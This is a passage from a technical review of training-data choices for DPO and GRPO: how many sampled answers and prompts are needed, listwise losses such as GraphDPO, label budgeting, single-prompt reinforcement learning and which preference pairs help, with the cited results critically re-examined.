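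They also tried rejected answers near $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$, and found no significant difference from using the worst answer. This comparison is not very informative, because the answer closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ or $\mu-4\sigma$ will often be the worst answer itself. The expected lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is $\mu-2.75\sigma$.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the worst answer is a poor choice of rejected answer because it leads to overfitting. They argue that the gap between the best and worst rewards grows with the number of answers until the DPO loss is nearly flat, which leaves little to learn from. But their argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains the policy's implicit rewards instead. Those implicit rewards usually start at zero for every answer, however far apart the reward model's scores are.

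Another possible reason is that the worst of 200 answers has an obvious fault, such as broken text, which the model rarely produces. Learning to avoid that fault would lower the training loss but hardly change the model's ordinary answers. Errors in the reward model could also matter, since it may overrate the top answer of 400. These errors don't seem to be the main problem here, because keeping that top answer and changing only the rejected one raised the win rate from 42.01% to 49.09%.

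### Best of many against worst of five

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues propose using the best of all $n$ answers as the chosen one, but the worst of only five random answers as the rejected one. Extra sampling then improves the chosen answer without making the rejected one more extreme. This fits with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which emphasises the quality of chosen answers.

They describe the worst of five answers as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but the match is loose. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five has an expected reward of about $\mu-1.16\sigma$ and falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ only 11% of the time. Bringing the expected worst reward down to $\mu-2\sigma$ would take about 27 answers. The results with 400 answers suggest that this matters little, since rejecting an answer near $\mu-\sigma$ worked nearly as well as rejecting one near $\mu-2\sigma$.

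With this fix, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop between 100 and 200 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model's performance also rose and then levelled off with a different reward model, Skywork. The benefit did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.9% with five answers, 75.2% with 20 and 77.3% with 200.

The improvement from using more answers is small for the extra computation. With 60,000 prompts, five answers each means generating and scoring 300,000 answers, while 200 each means 12 million. Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method with 400 answers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 45.2% in their own run with five. However, Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO on that model with five answers. The 49.1% also matches the table's result for rejecting the answer nearest $\mu-2\sigma$, so it may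 not come from the worst-of-five version.

A smaller increase in the number of answers, from five to eight, gave a smaller gain in Huang and Goyal (2025), *DCRM*. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat, they chose the pair with the largest reward gap relative to how different the two texts were, rather than simply pairing the best with the worst. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.41% with five answers to 23.35% with eight, compared with 12.57% before training. A 0.9-point difference on one model could easily be chance. Huang and Goyal suspect that answers from a single model are too alike for a larger sample to add much.

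Sampling about five answers therefore seems a sensible default for a developer who uses one pair per prompt. More are worth trying when sampling takes little compute, provided that the rejected answer isn't the worst of a very large sample.

### Losses that use every answer

Pairing the best with the worst discards three of five answers, or six of eight. Alternatives are to average the DPO loss over all the pairs in a group, or to train on the whole ranking at once with a listwise loss.

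Many listwise losses extend the Bradley-Terry formula with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer. This works well when the answers have a clear order, but a checker often gives several answers the same score. Suppose three of eight answers to a maths problem are right and five are wrong. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 compare a right answer with a wrong one and 13 are ties. A loss that needs a strict ranking has to order the tied answers arbitrarily, so the policy learns preferences between answers that the checker scored equally.

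Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, designed GraphDPO to avoid this. It compares each answer only with those that scored strictly lower. With $\hat r_i$ for the implicit reward of answer $i$, the loss for that answer is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i} + \sum_{j \,:\, y_i \succ y_j} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

GraphDPO averages this over all the answers that are better than at least one other. In the maths example, each of the three right answers is compared with all five wrong ones, but not with the other right ones. With only two answers, one better than the other, the formula becomes the DPO loss.

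They tested the losses on Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, sampling eight answers per prompt from the policy as it trained. MATH-500 contains competition maths problems, and APPS contains programming tasks. PRO and LiPO are earlier listwise methods.

| Loss | How it uses the eight answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best against worst | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
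| PRO | Strict ranking | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| LiPO | Strict ranking, with some comparisons weighted more | 89.65% | 85.40% | 68.96% |
| GraphDPO | Each answer against all worse ones, ignoring ties | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

PRO used all eight answers but scored at most 1.8 points higher than DPO, and slightly lower on MATH-500. GraphDPO scored 4.6 to 5.4 points higher than DPO. This suggests that handling ties correctly matters more than including every answer.

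Part of the gap may have another cause. Liu, Sun and colleagues also trained GraphDPO on GSM8K with fewer answers per prompt. It scored 88.78% with two answers, 92.04% with four, 92.13% with six and 92.42% with eight. With two answers, its loss is the same as DPO's, yet it still scored higher than DPO trained on the best and worst of eight. That difference may come from chance or from other parts of the training setup, such as the KL penalty that GraphDPO adds to its loss.

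In the same experiment, gains levelled off after four answers. A known correct solution can replace some of the sampling. With one added to each group as a further good answer, GraphDPO scored 91.81% with only two sampled answers, about the same as with four sampled answers and no solution. With eight sampled answers, the solution added just 0.3 points.

A listwise loss can also use the size of the differences between answers. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each answer a target share of the preference, so two good answers can both have large shares. They then train the policy to match these shares across the list. Averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, their method scored 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than DPO on each of the four models they tried. The method also combines separate ratings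 for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty in varying proportions, so these gains don't show how much the list contributes by itself.

### More prompts or more answers?

Sampling an answer usually costs much less than paying a person to judge it. A developer who can afford a fixed number of labels therefore has to decide whether to use them on more prompts or on more answers per prompt.

How many answers each prompt needs depends partly on whether a label compares two answers or scores one. Suppose a developer can collect 6,000 labels. If each label compares two answers, labelling one pair for each of 6,000 prompts gives 6,000 independent differences in reward. Labelling all six pairs of four answers covers 1,000 prompts and gives only 3,000 independent differences, though the extra comparisons make each estimate less noisy. If each label scores one answer, 6,000 labels cover either 3,000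 prompts with two answers each, which gives 3,000 independent differences, or 1,500 prompts with four answers each, which gives 4,500. With four answers, DPO benefits from the extra differences only if it trains on more than one pair per prompt.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for training language models after pretraining. An early experiment for this recipe compared 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, each with a different prompt, with sets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs that reused the same prompts with other pairs of answers. The larger sets brought little or no average improvement, but adding new prompts did help. In line with this result, the released dataset repeats few prompts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports only about 6,000 duplicated prompts, with 264,806 pairs left after removing the duplicates.

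Four answers to each of 64,000 prompts give six pairs per prompt, and the total is almost exactly the size of the largest set in this experiment. GPT-4 had already scored all four answers, so the extra pairs reused existing labels. The experiment shows that drawing more pairs from the same scores adds little. It did not test the effect of paying for new labels on new answers, so it does not settle how a developer should spend a labelling budget.

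Han and colleagues start from a different idea: generate many answers, then pay for labels only on the most informative pairs. They prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of the DPO policy from the best possible one under the KL-regularised objective is proportional, up to constants, to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. The matrix $I$ measures how much an error in each direction of the model's parameters harms the policy, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the selected pairs provide about each direction. The dagger denotes a form of matrix inverse, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

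Suppose there are two directions, and each pair reveals only one of them. Errors in the first direction are nine times as harmful as errors in the second. If a fraction $p$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20. Putting three-quarters of the labels on the first direction gives 16, the lowest possible value, so the developer needs 20% fewer labels than an even split would for the same accuracy.

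The ideal selection depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training, so Han and colleagues calculate the selection from the reference model instead. This calculation needs no labels. In simulations where they knew the true rewards, it worked almost as well as the ideal selection and better than picking pairs at random. Picking the answers that the reference model was most likely to give worked poorly, so an answer's probability is a bad guide to how useful it is to label.

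They also tested the method on language models. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to provide the reward. With two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they used the method to select 175 prompts to label. Separately, they took 175 prompts with eight answers each and used the method to select one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. Both selections led to a higher reward at the same KL divergence than an arbitrary choice.

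In a larger test, Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on their selection again did better than one trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. These are small models by current standards. They also did not compare selecting prompts with selecting answers, so their results support selecting both carefully but do not show which deserves more of the budget.

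## How many answers and prompts does on-policy reinforcement learning need?

GRPO, like DPO, learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, so it needs at least two answers per prompt with different scores. On mathematics problems, two answers per prompt have worked almost as well as sixteen, and some models have improved a lot from training on a single prompt. Both results depend on the model already solving the training problems some of the time. The single-prompt runs also used well over a million sampled answers, so they did not save computation.

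### Why a group needs both right and wrong answers

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. How often this happens depends on the model's success rate $p$ on the prompt and on the group size $G$. If the answers are sampled independently, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one of each, is therefore

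$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 95% of the time gives mixed groups as rarely as one it solves 5% of the time. So besides a checker, GRPO needs prompts that the model sometimes solves. If the model never solves a problem, a larger group doesn't help.

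Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with published results from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong, compared with 32% for 16 answers and 17% for 64. They overstate the share of problems that would give no signal at any group size when they put it at 11.2%, which is the share the model solved in either none or all of its 64 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would still fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

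Developers deal with such groups in several ways. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts to replace them. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) filtered their prompts before training a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. From about 140,000 theorem statements, they kept 10,000 that an earlier, very large search had proved. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) instead uses a teacher's guidance on problems that the model failed in all 64 attempts. These problems made up about 7% of one training set.

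The formula covers only right-or-wrong scores. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so almost every group has differences to learn from. Some of these differences are noise, and GRPO scales up small differences as well as large ones because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

### GRPO as a comparison between answers

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that the group of answers in GRPO matters mainly because it supplies right and wrong answers to compare, as in DPO. The usual explanation is that the group's average reward estimates the expected reward, which suggests that larger groups should work better.

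Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are right. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability of the right answers, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the wrong ones. GRPO's update for the prompt is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

This raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. The multiplier in front equals the standard deviation of the group's scores, which Bay and Yearick prove for any group size. In the earlier example, one answer out of four is right, and the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Averaging over the four answers gives the right answer a weight of $1.73/4 = 0.43$ and the three wrong ones a combined weight of −0.43. The standard deviation of the four scores is also 0.43.

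In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when none are. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the variance, which is 0.25 when four answers are right and 0.11 when one is, so lopsided groups count for relatively less.

In a language model, the size of the update depends on both the standard deviation and how much the two average gradients differ. Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as exactly the size of the update, which is true for a policy with one parameter. The identity applies only to the first update on freshly sampled answers, before clipping has any effect, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

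DPO's gradient contains the same kind of difference, between one chosen and one rejected answer. But DPO gives a pair less weight once the policy's implicit rewards rank it correctly, whereas GRPO's multiplier depends only on how evenly the group is split.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the comparison reduces noise. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt have a lot in common, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels some of the random variation. If the two gradients have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, their difference has $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of either one, so simple subtraction reduces noise only when $\rho$ is above 0.5.

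With two answers per prompt, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1 if exactly one is right, and gives both zero otherwise. If the true success rate is $p$, a right answer's advantage averages $1-p$ over many pairs, because it gets +1 only when the other answer is wrong. A wrong answer's advantage averages $-p$. Subtracting $p$ from each score would give these same values. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but training uses thousands of pairs.

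Pairs lose some information about how rare a success is, so they give rare successes less weight than larger groups do. A single right answer among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, but a right answer paired with a wrong one has an advantage of 1, however hard the problem is.

### Two answers against sixteen

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. In separate runs, they trained two of the three on 7,500 problems from DAPO-Math. Each run went through its problems ten times. The table shows average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from their published scores.

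| Model and training problems | Before training | Two answers | Sixteen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% |

Wu and colleagues report that two answers kept 98.1% of the performance of sixteen, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. But the models could already solve some of the problems before training. Two answers still gave about 94% of the improvement that sixteen gave in the table. Wu and colleagues report that two answers also worked on geometry problems with images and on programming.

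The largest loss was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. After training with sixteen answers, the DeepSeek model solved 56.4% of them at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 46.8% after training with two. The difference is only about three problems, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH did better with two answers on the same measure (38.9% against 34.2%).

The runs differed in learning rate as well as group size. Every batch contained 512 answers, either sixteen each for 32 prompts or two each for 256 prompts. The two-answer runs therefore made one-eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues used a learning rate eight times as high to compensate. A developer who changes only the group size may get a different result.

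Wu and colleagues argue that the total number of attempts matters more than how they are grouped, even when success is rare and small groups seem most likely to fail. This is right for a fixed number of samples. At a 5% success rate, one group of sixteen has a 56% chance of containing both a success and a failure, and eight separate pairs have a 55% chance of including at least one such pair. If the model improves between pairs, the chance for the pairs is higher.

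But in their main experiment, the model made only 20 attempts at each problem over ten passes with pairs, compared with 160 with groups of sixteen. For a problem with a constant 1% success rate, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160. The three models scored between 32% and 65% on MATH-500 before training, so their success rates on most of the MATH training problems were probably well above 1%. The results support using pairs on problems that the model solves fairly often, but they provide little evidence about very hard ones.

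A model may sample a rare correct answer and still not learn from it. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GRPO with 32 sampled answers per theorem improved the model's chance of finding a proof within 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original. Training almost never raised the probability of the correct proofs that the model had been least likely to write.

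They therefore reduced the reward for the more probable correct answers in each group. Over one pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model found proofs for 7,707, standard GRPO for 7,860, and their best version for 8,065. That version also used a stronger KL penalty and made two passes over each batch instead of one.

### Should harder prompts get more answers?

With a fixed group size, every prompt gets the same number of samples, although some prompts need far more than others to give a mixed group. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for its average multiplier to reach 95% of the value for a very large group. They get 11 answers at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Training can still work with smaller groups. Pairs worked well in Wu and colleagues' experiments, although their average multiplier reaches only 50% of the large-group value even at a 50% success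 rate.

Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, keep the total number of answers fixed but divide it unevenly. They found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts for its first right answer on more than 28% of the MATH training problems. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, works as follows:

1. Start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each problem in the batch.
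2. Sample an answer to one problem, check it, and update the estimate of that problem's success rate.
3. Look up which problem to sample next in a table computed before training. The table aims to make the lowest score variance in the batch as high as possible.
4. Repeat until the batch has used its fixed number of answers.

In the paper's illustration, a model samples sixteen answers across four problems. On two of the problems, it gets one right and one wrong answer in its first two attempts and makes no more. It makes five attempts at one of the remaining problems and seven at the other.

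The method improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset tested with standard GRPO. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 42.6% to 48.6% and Gemma 3 4B from 63.2% to 68.0%, but Qwen2-Math-1.5B rose only from 56.2% to 57.4%. Gains tended to be larger when the problems varied more in difficulty. The table grows very quickly with the number of problems in a batch, which is one practical limit.

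Sampling more answers for prompts without a mixed group is wasteful if the model can't solve them. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, sampling fewer answers for prompts that repeatedly produce groups with no differences in reward. Both rules can make sense, because a hard problem and an impossible one look alike at first. A model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, but fails 64 times in a row only 4% of the time. It therefore seems sensible to sample more answers for hard problems at first, then fewer for those the model still fails after many attempts.

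### Training on a single prompt

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in separate runs, each on a single mathematics problem. Training on the best problem raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on all 1,209 problems in the set from which that problem was taken.

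In another problem that worked nearly as well, the model has to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The stored answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.8 in about 6% of its attempts. At that rate, about 40% of groups of eight attempts would contain both 12.8 and other answers.

Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight answers per copy, or 1,024 answers. The table compares this with Wu and colleagues' experiments.

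| Training run | Different prompts | Group size | Total answers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, pairs | 7,500 | 2 | 150,000 |
| Wu and colleagues, groups of sixteen | 7,500 | 16 | 1.2 million |
| Wang and colleagues, wind problem, up to the best MATH-500 score | 1 | 8 | 1.9 million |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one prompt does not save computation and may need more. They also had to train on the full set for 500 steps to rank the problems, although many of the lower-ranked ones worked too. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never produced a rewarded answer to either, because one had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard.

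The model solved the wind problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its average score on other problems rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. The mixed-group formula helps explain this, because at a 99% success rate, 8% of groups of eight are still mixed, or about ten of the 128 groups in each step. The training also included a term that rewards varied output. Without it, the model improved little after step 150.

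A single problem cannot teach a model much mathematics, so most of the improvement probably comes from using abilities it already had. Part of the improvement is in formatting, because the untrained model often repeated itself at the end of its text without giving a final answer that the checker could read. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, training on the wind problem raised the MATH-500 score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers. Over six benchmarks, the format reward gave about two-thirds of the improvement that rewarding correct answers did.

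Putting the wind problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. This is close to the 79.2% it reached after reinforcement learning on that problem.

*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) re-scores the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning, using a program that accepts an answer wherever it appears in the text. Format accounted for most of the apparent gain on multiple-choice questions outside the training subject in 7-billion-parameter models trained on larger sets, but almost none of it in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe.

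Results on other models and tasks are mixed. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found an average gain of only 1.5 points with one problem and 2.3 with all 1,209. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one example worked only when the model was already well suited to the task. On logic puzzles, the models learned the type of puzzle they trained on but did not improve on other types. However, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one specially designed problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did.

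*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used randomly sampled sets of 8 to 2,048 prompts, so it did not need a way to pick good prompts. Larger sets generally did only slightly better than eight prompts at the step where the eight-prompt run levelled off. This comparison favours small sets, because larger sets may keep helping after that point. The study also found that Llama models behaved more like Qwen models after further pretraining on mathematics, which supports the view that a few prompts are enough only when the model already has the relevant knowledge.

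The best number of prompts also depends on how long training lasts and how varied the prompts are. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on 100 problems of mixed difficulty reached 50.0% accuracy after 300 steps, about the same as models trained on 500 easy problems. Models trained on 500 mixed problems reached only 40.0%, but they were still improving when training stopped.

More prompts clearly helped in *CUA-Gym* (2026), which used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train a 35-billion-parameter model to operate a computer. The final score rose with each increase in the number of training tasks, from 1,400 to 3,000 to 12,000, and the run with 12,000 showed no sign of levelling off.

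## Which answers make a useful preference pair?

When the chosen answers are much better than what the model already writes, their quality matters more than that of the rejected answers. But DPO can also improve a model with pairs in which both answers are worse than its own, provided that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. Two groups of researchers reported these findings, which seem to conflict even though both groups trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training.

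### The policy that minimises the loss

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers dominates. They first work out which policy would minimise the DPO loss on a given dataset. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected answer is $y$. If the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, the policy is

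$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Minimising the DPO loss means predicting as well as possible which answer in a pair was chosen, and the best predictor is how much more often each answer appears as chosen than as rejected.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a trained model is unlikely to write much better answers than the chosen ones. The formula supports this in the case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then cancel and the policy exactly matches the distribution of chosen answers.

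In other cases the policy can do better than the chosen answers. Suppose that 50% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are correct, but only 40% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones are. Correct answers are then twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are 0.75 times as common. If we treat all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike, the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives correct answers a share of 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$ their share is more than 99.99%. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

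Pan and colleagues also argue that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good answer that appears in no pair. But their proof treats each answer separately, and a real model cannot change one answer's probability without affecting others.

### Changing one answer at a time

To test their view, Pan and colleagues collected five answers of different quality to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They scored the answers with a Skywork reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on different combinations of these answers. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

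| Chosen | Rejected | Average reward, chosen | Average reward, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen answer affected the win rate more than changing the rejected answer, even though average reward varied more among the rejected answers (by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen ones). When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate ranged only from 33.6% to 36.5%, depending on which answer was rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, it ranged from 25.8% to 36.5%, depending on which answer was chosen.

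The chosen answer mattered much less on some other benchmarks. Across all seven combinations, scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% on GSM8K, and between 75.8% and 77.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The evidence that chosen answers matter most therefore comes mainly from chat and from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where improving the chosen answers raised the score from 56.1% to 62.2%.

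Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. With the gap held at about 3.5 reward points, increasing the average reward of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98 raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the gap at about 1.4 points, increasing that average from −6.59 to −3.56 raised the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%.

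They then kept the chosen answers and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 points raised it from 28.4% to 29.2%. Once the answers differ enough to give a clear signal, making the rejected one even worse seems to add little.

### Rejected answers from the model itself

Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, DPO becomes almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers when those answers stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. A policy's probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the policy's own answers. Early in training every pair has a weight close to 0.5, so the terms that push down the rejected answers cancel on average. This leaves the SFT gradient and a KL penalty.

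Their experiments support this. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with fresh rejected answers reached a win rate of 37.6%, and continued SFT on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst UltraFeedback answers reached 36.5%, so imitating the best answers gives nearly all the improvement in chat. This suggests that the chosen answers were much better than the model's own, which is when their quality should matter most.

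Pan and colleagues also tried adding some of the model's own answers to a fixed dataset. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward. Their published procedure drops the original rejected answer and pairs this new answer with the original chosen one. Whichever of the two has the higher reward becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one.

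With the best answers as chosen, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with 10% of prompts and 39.2% with 20%. With medium-quality chosen answers, it rose only from 26.7% to 27.7% and 27.4%. Pan and colleagues use 25.8% as the baseline for the medium-quality results, but that figure is for low-quality chosen answers. They conclude that a model's own answers add to good data but cannot make up for poor data. This is plausible, but they compared only two datasets, whose rejected answers also differed in quality.

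### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two answers, the "delta", can be enough to improve a model. The chosen answer doesn't have to be better than the model's own, and may even be so weak that SFT on it would make the model worse.

Their simplest test counts section headings in bold. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. So DPO taught the model to write more headings rather than to match the number in the chosen answers. For most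 qualities of an answer, going this far past the chosen examples would be a fault.

In a second test, which used ordinary answers, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so no chosen answer came from a better model. The model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It instead fell to 62.7 with SFT on the model's own answers, and to 63.2 with the preference pairs reversed. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that the gain came from which answer in each pair was marked as preferred.

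The original Tülu 3 preference data uses answers from many strong models, and its GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. To test the idea at full scale, Geng and colleagues replaced this data with answers from two small models and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. This rule needs no judge, but when they checked it against GPT-4o, the two agreed on 80.5% of the pairs. The table shows results for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averaged over 11 benchmarks.

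| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO | GSM8K score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | GSM8K after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 | Many models | 84.2 |

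The best of these small-model datasets matched the original data, but some of the improvement may come from better chosen answers, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT (31.2). The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. They raised the GSM8K score by 3.8 points, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored almost 10 points lower than the model being trained.

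### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Here each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on how closely that direction matches the true one. A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the true direction, and one that is right 60% of the time has a similarity of 0.31. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The combined step has a component of $0.59 - 0.31 = 0.28$ in the true direction, however good the student already is.

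The step also includes the difference between the two teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random teacher errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors, so the teachers' errors do little harm if training stops early enough. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve a student that is right 80% of the time.

The argument depends on the teachers' errors being random. Two language models can also differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, such as answer length, and then every pair trains the policy towards the same irrelevant trait.

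A larger model can also be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's answers, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the small models' answers account for only part of the drop.

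### How large the difference should be

To test how the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers affects learning, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also helped, but made little difference once they were about as good as those of the model being trained.

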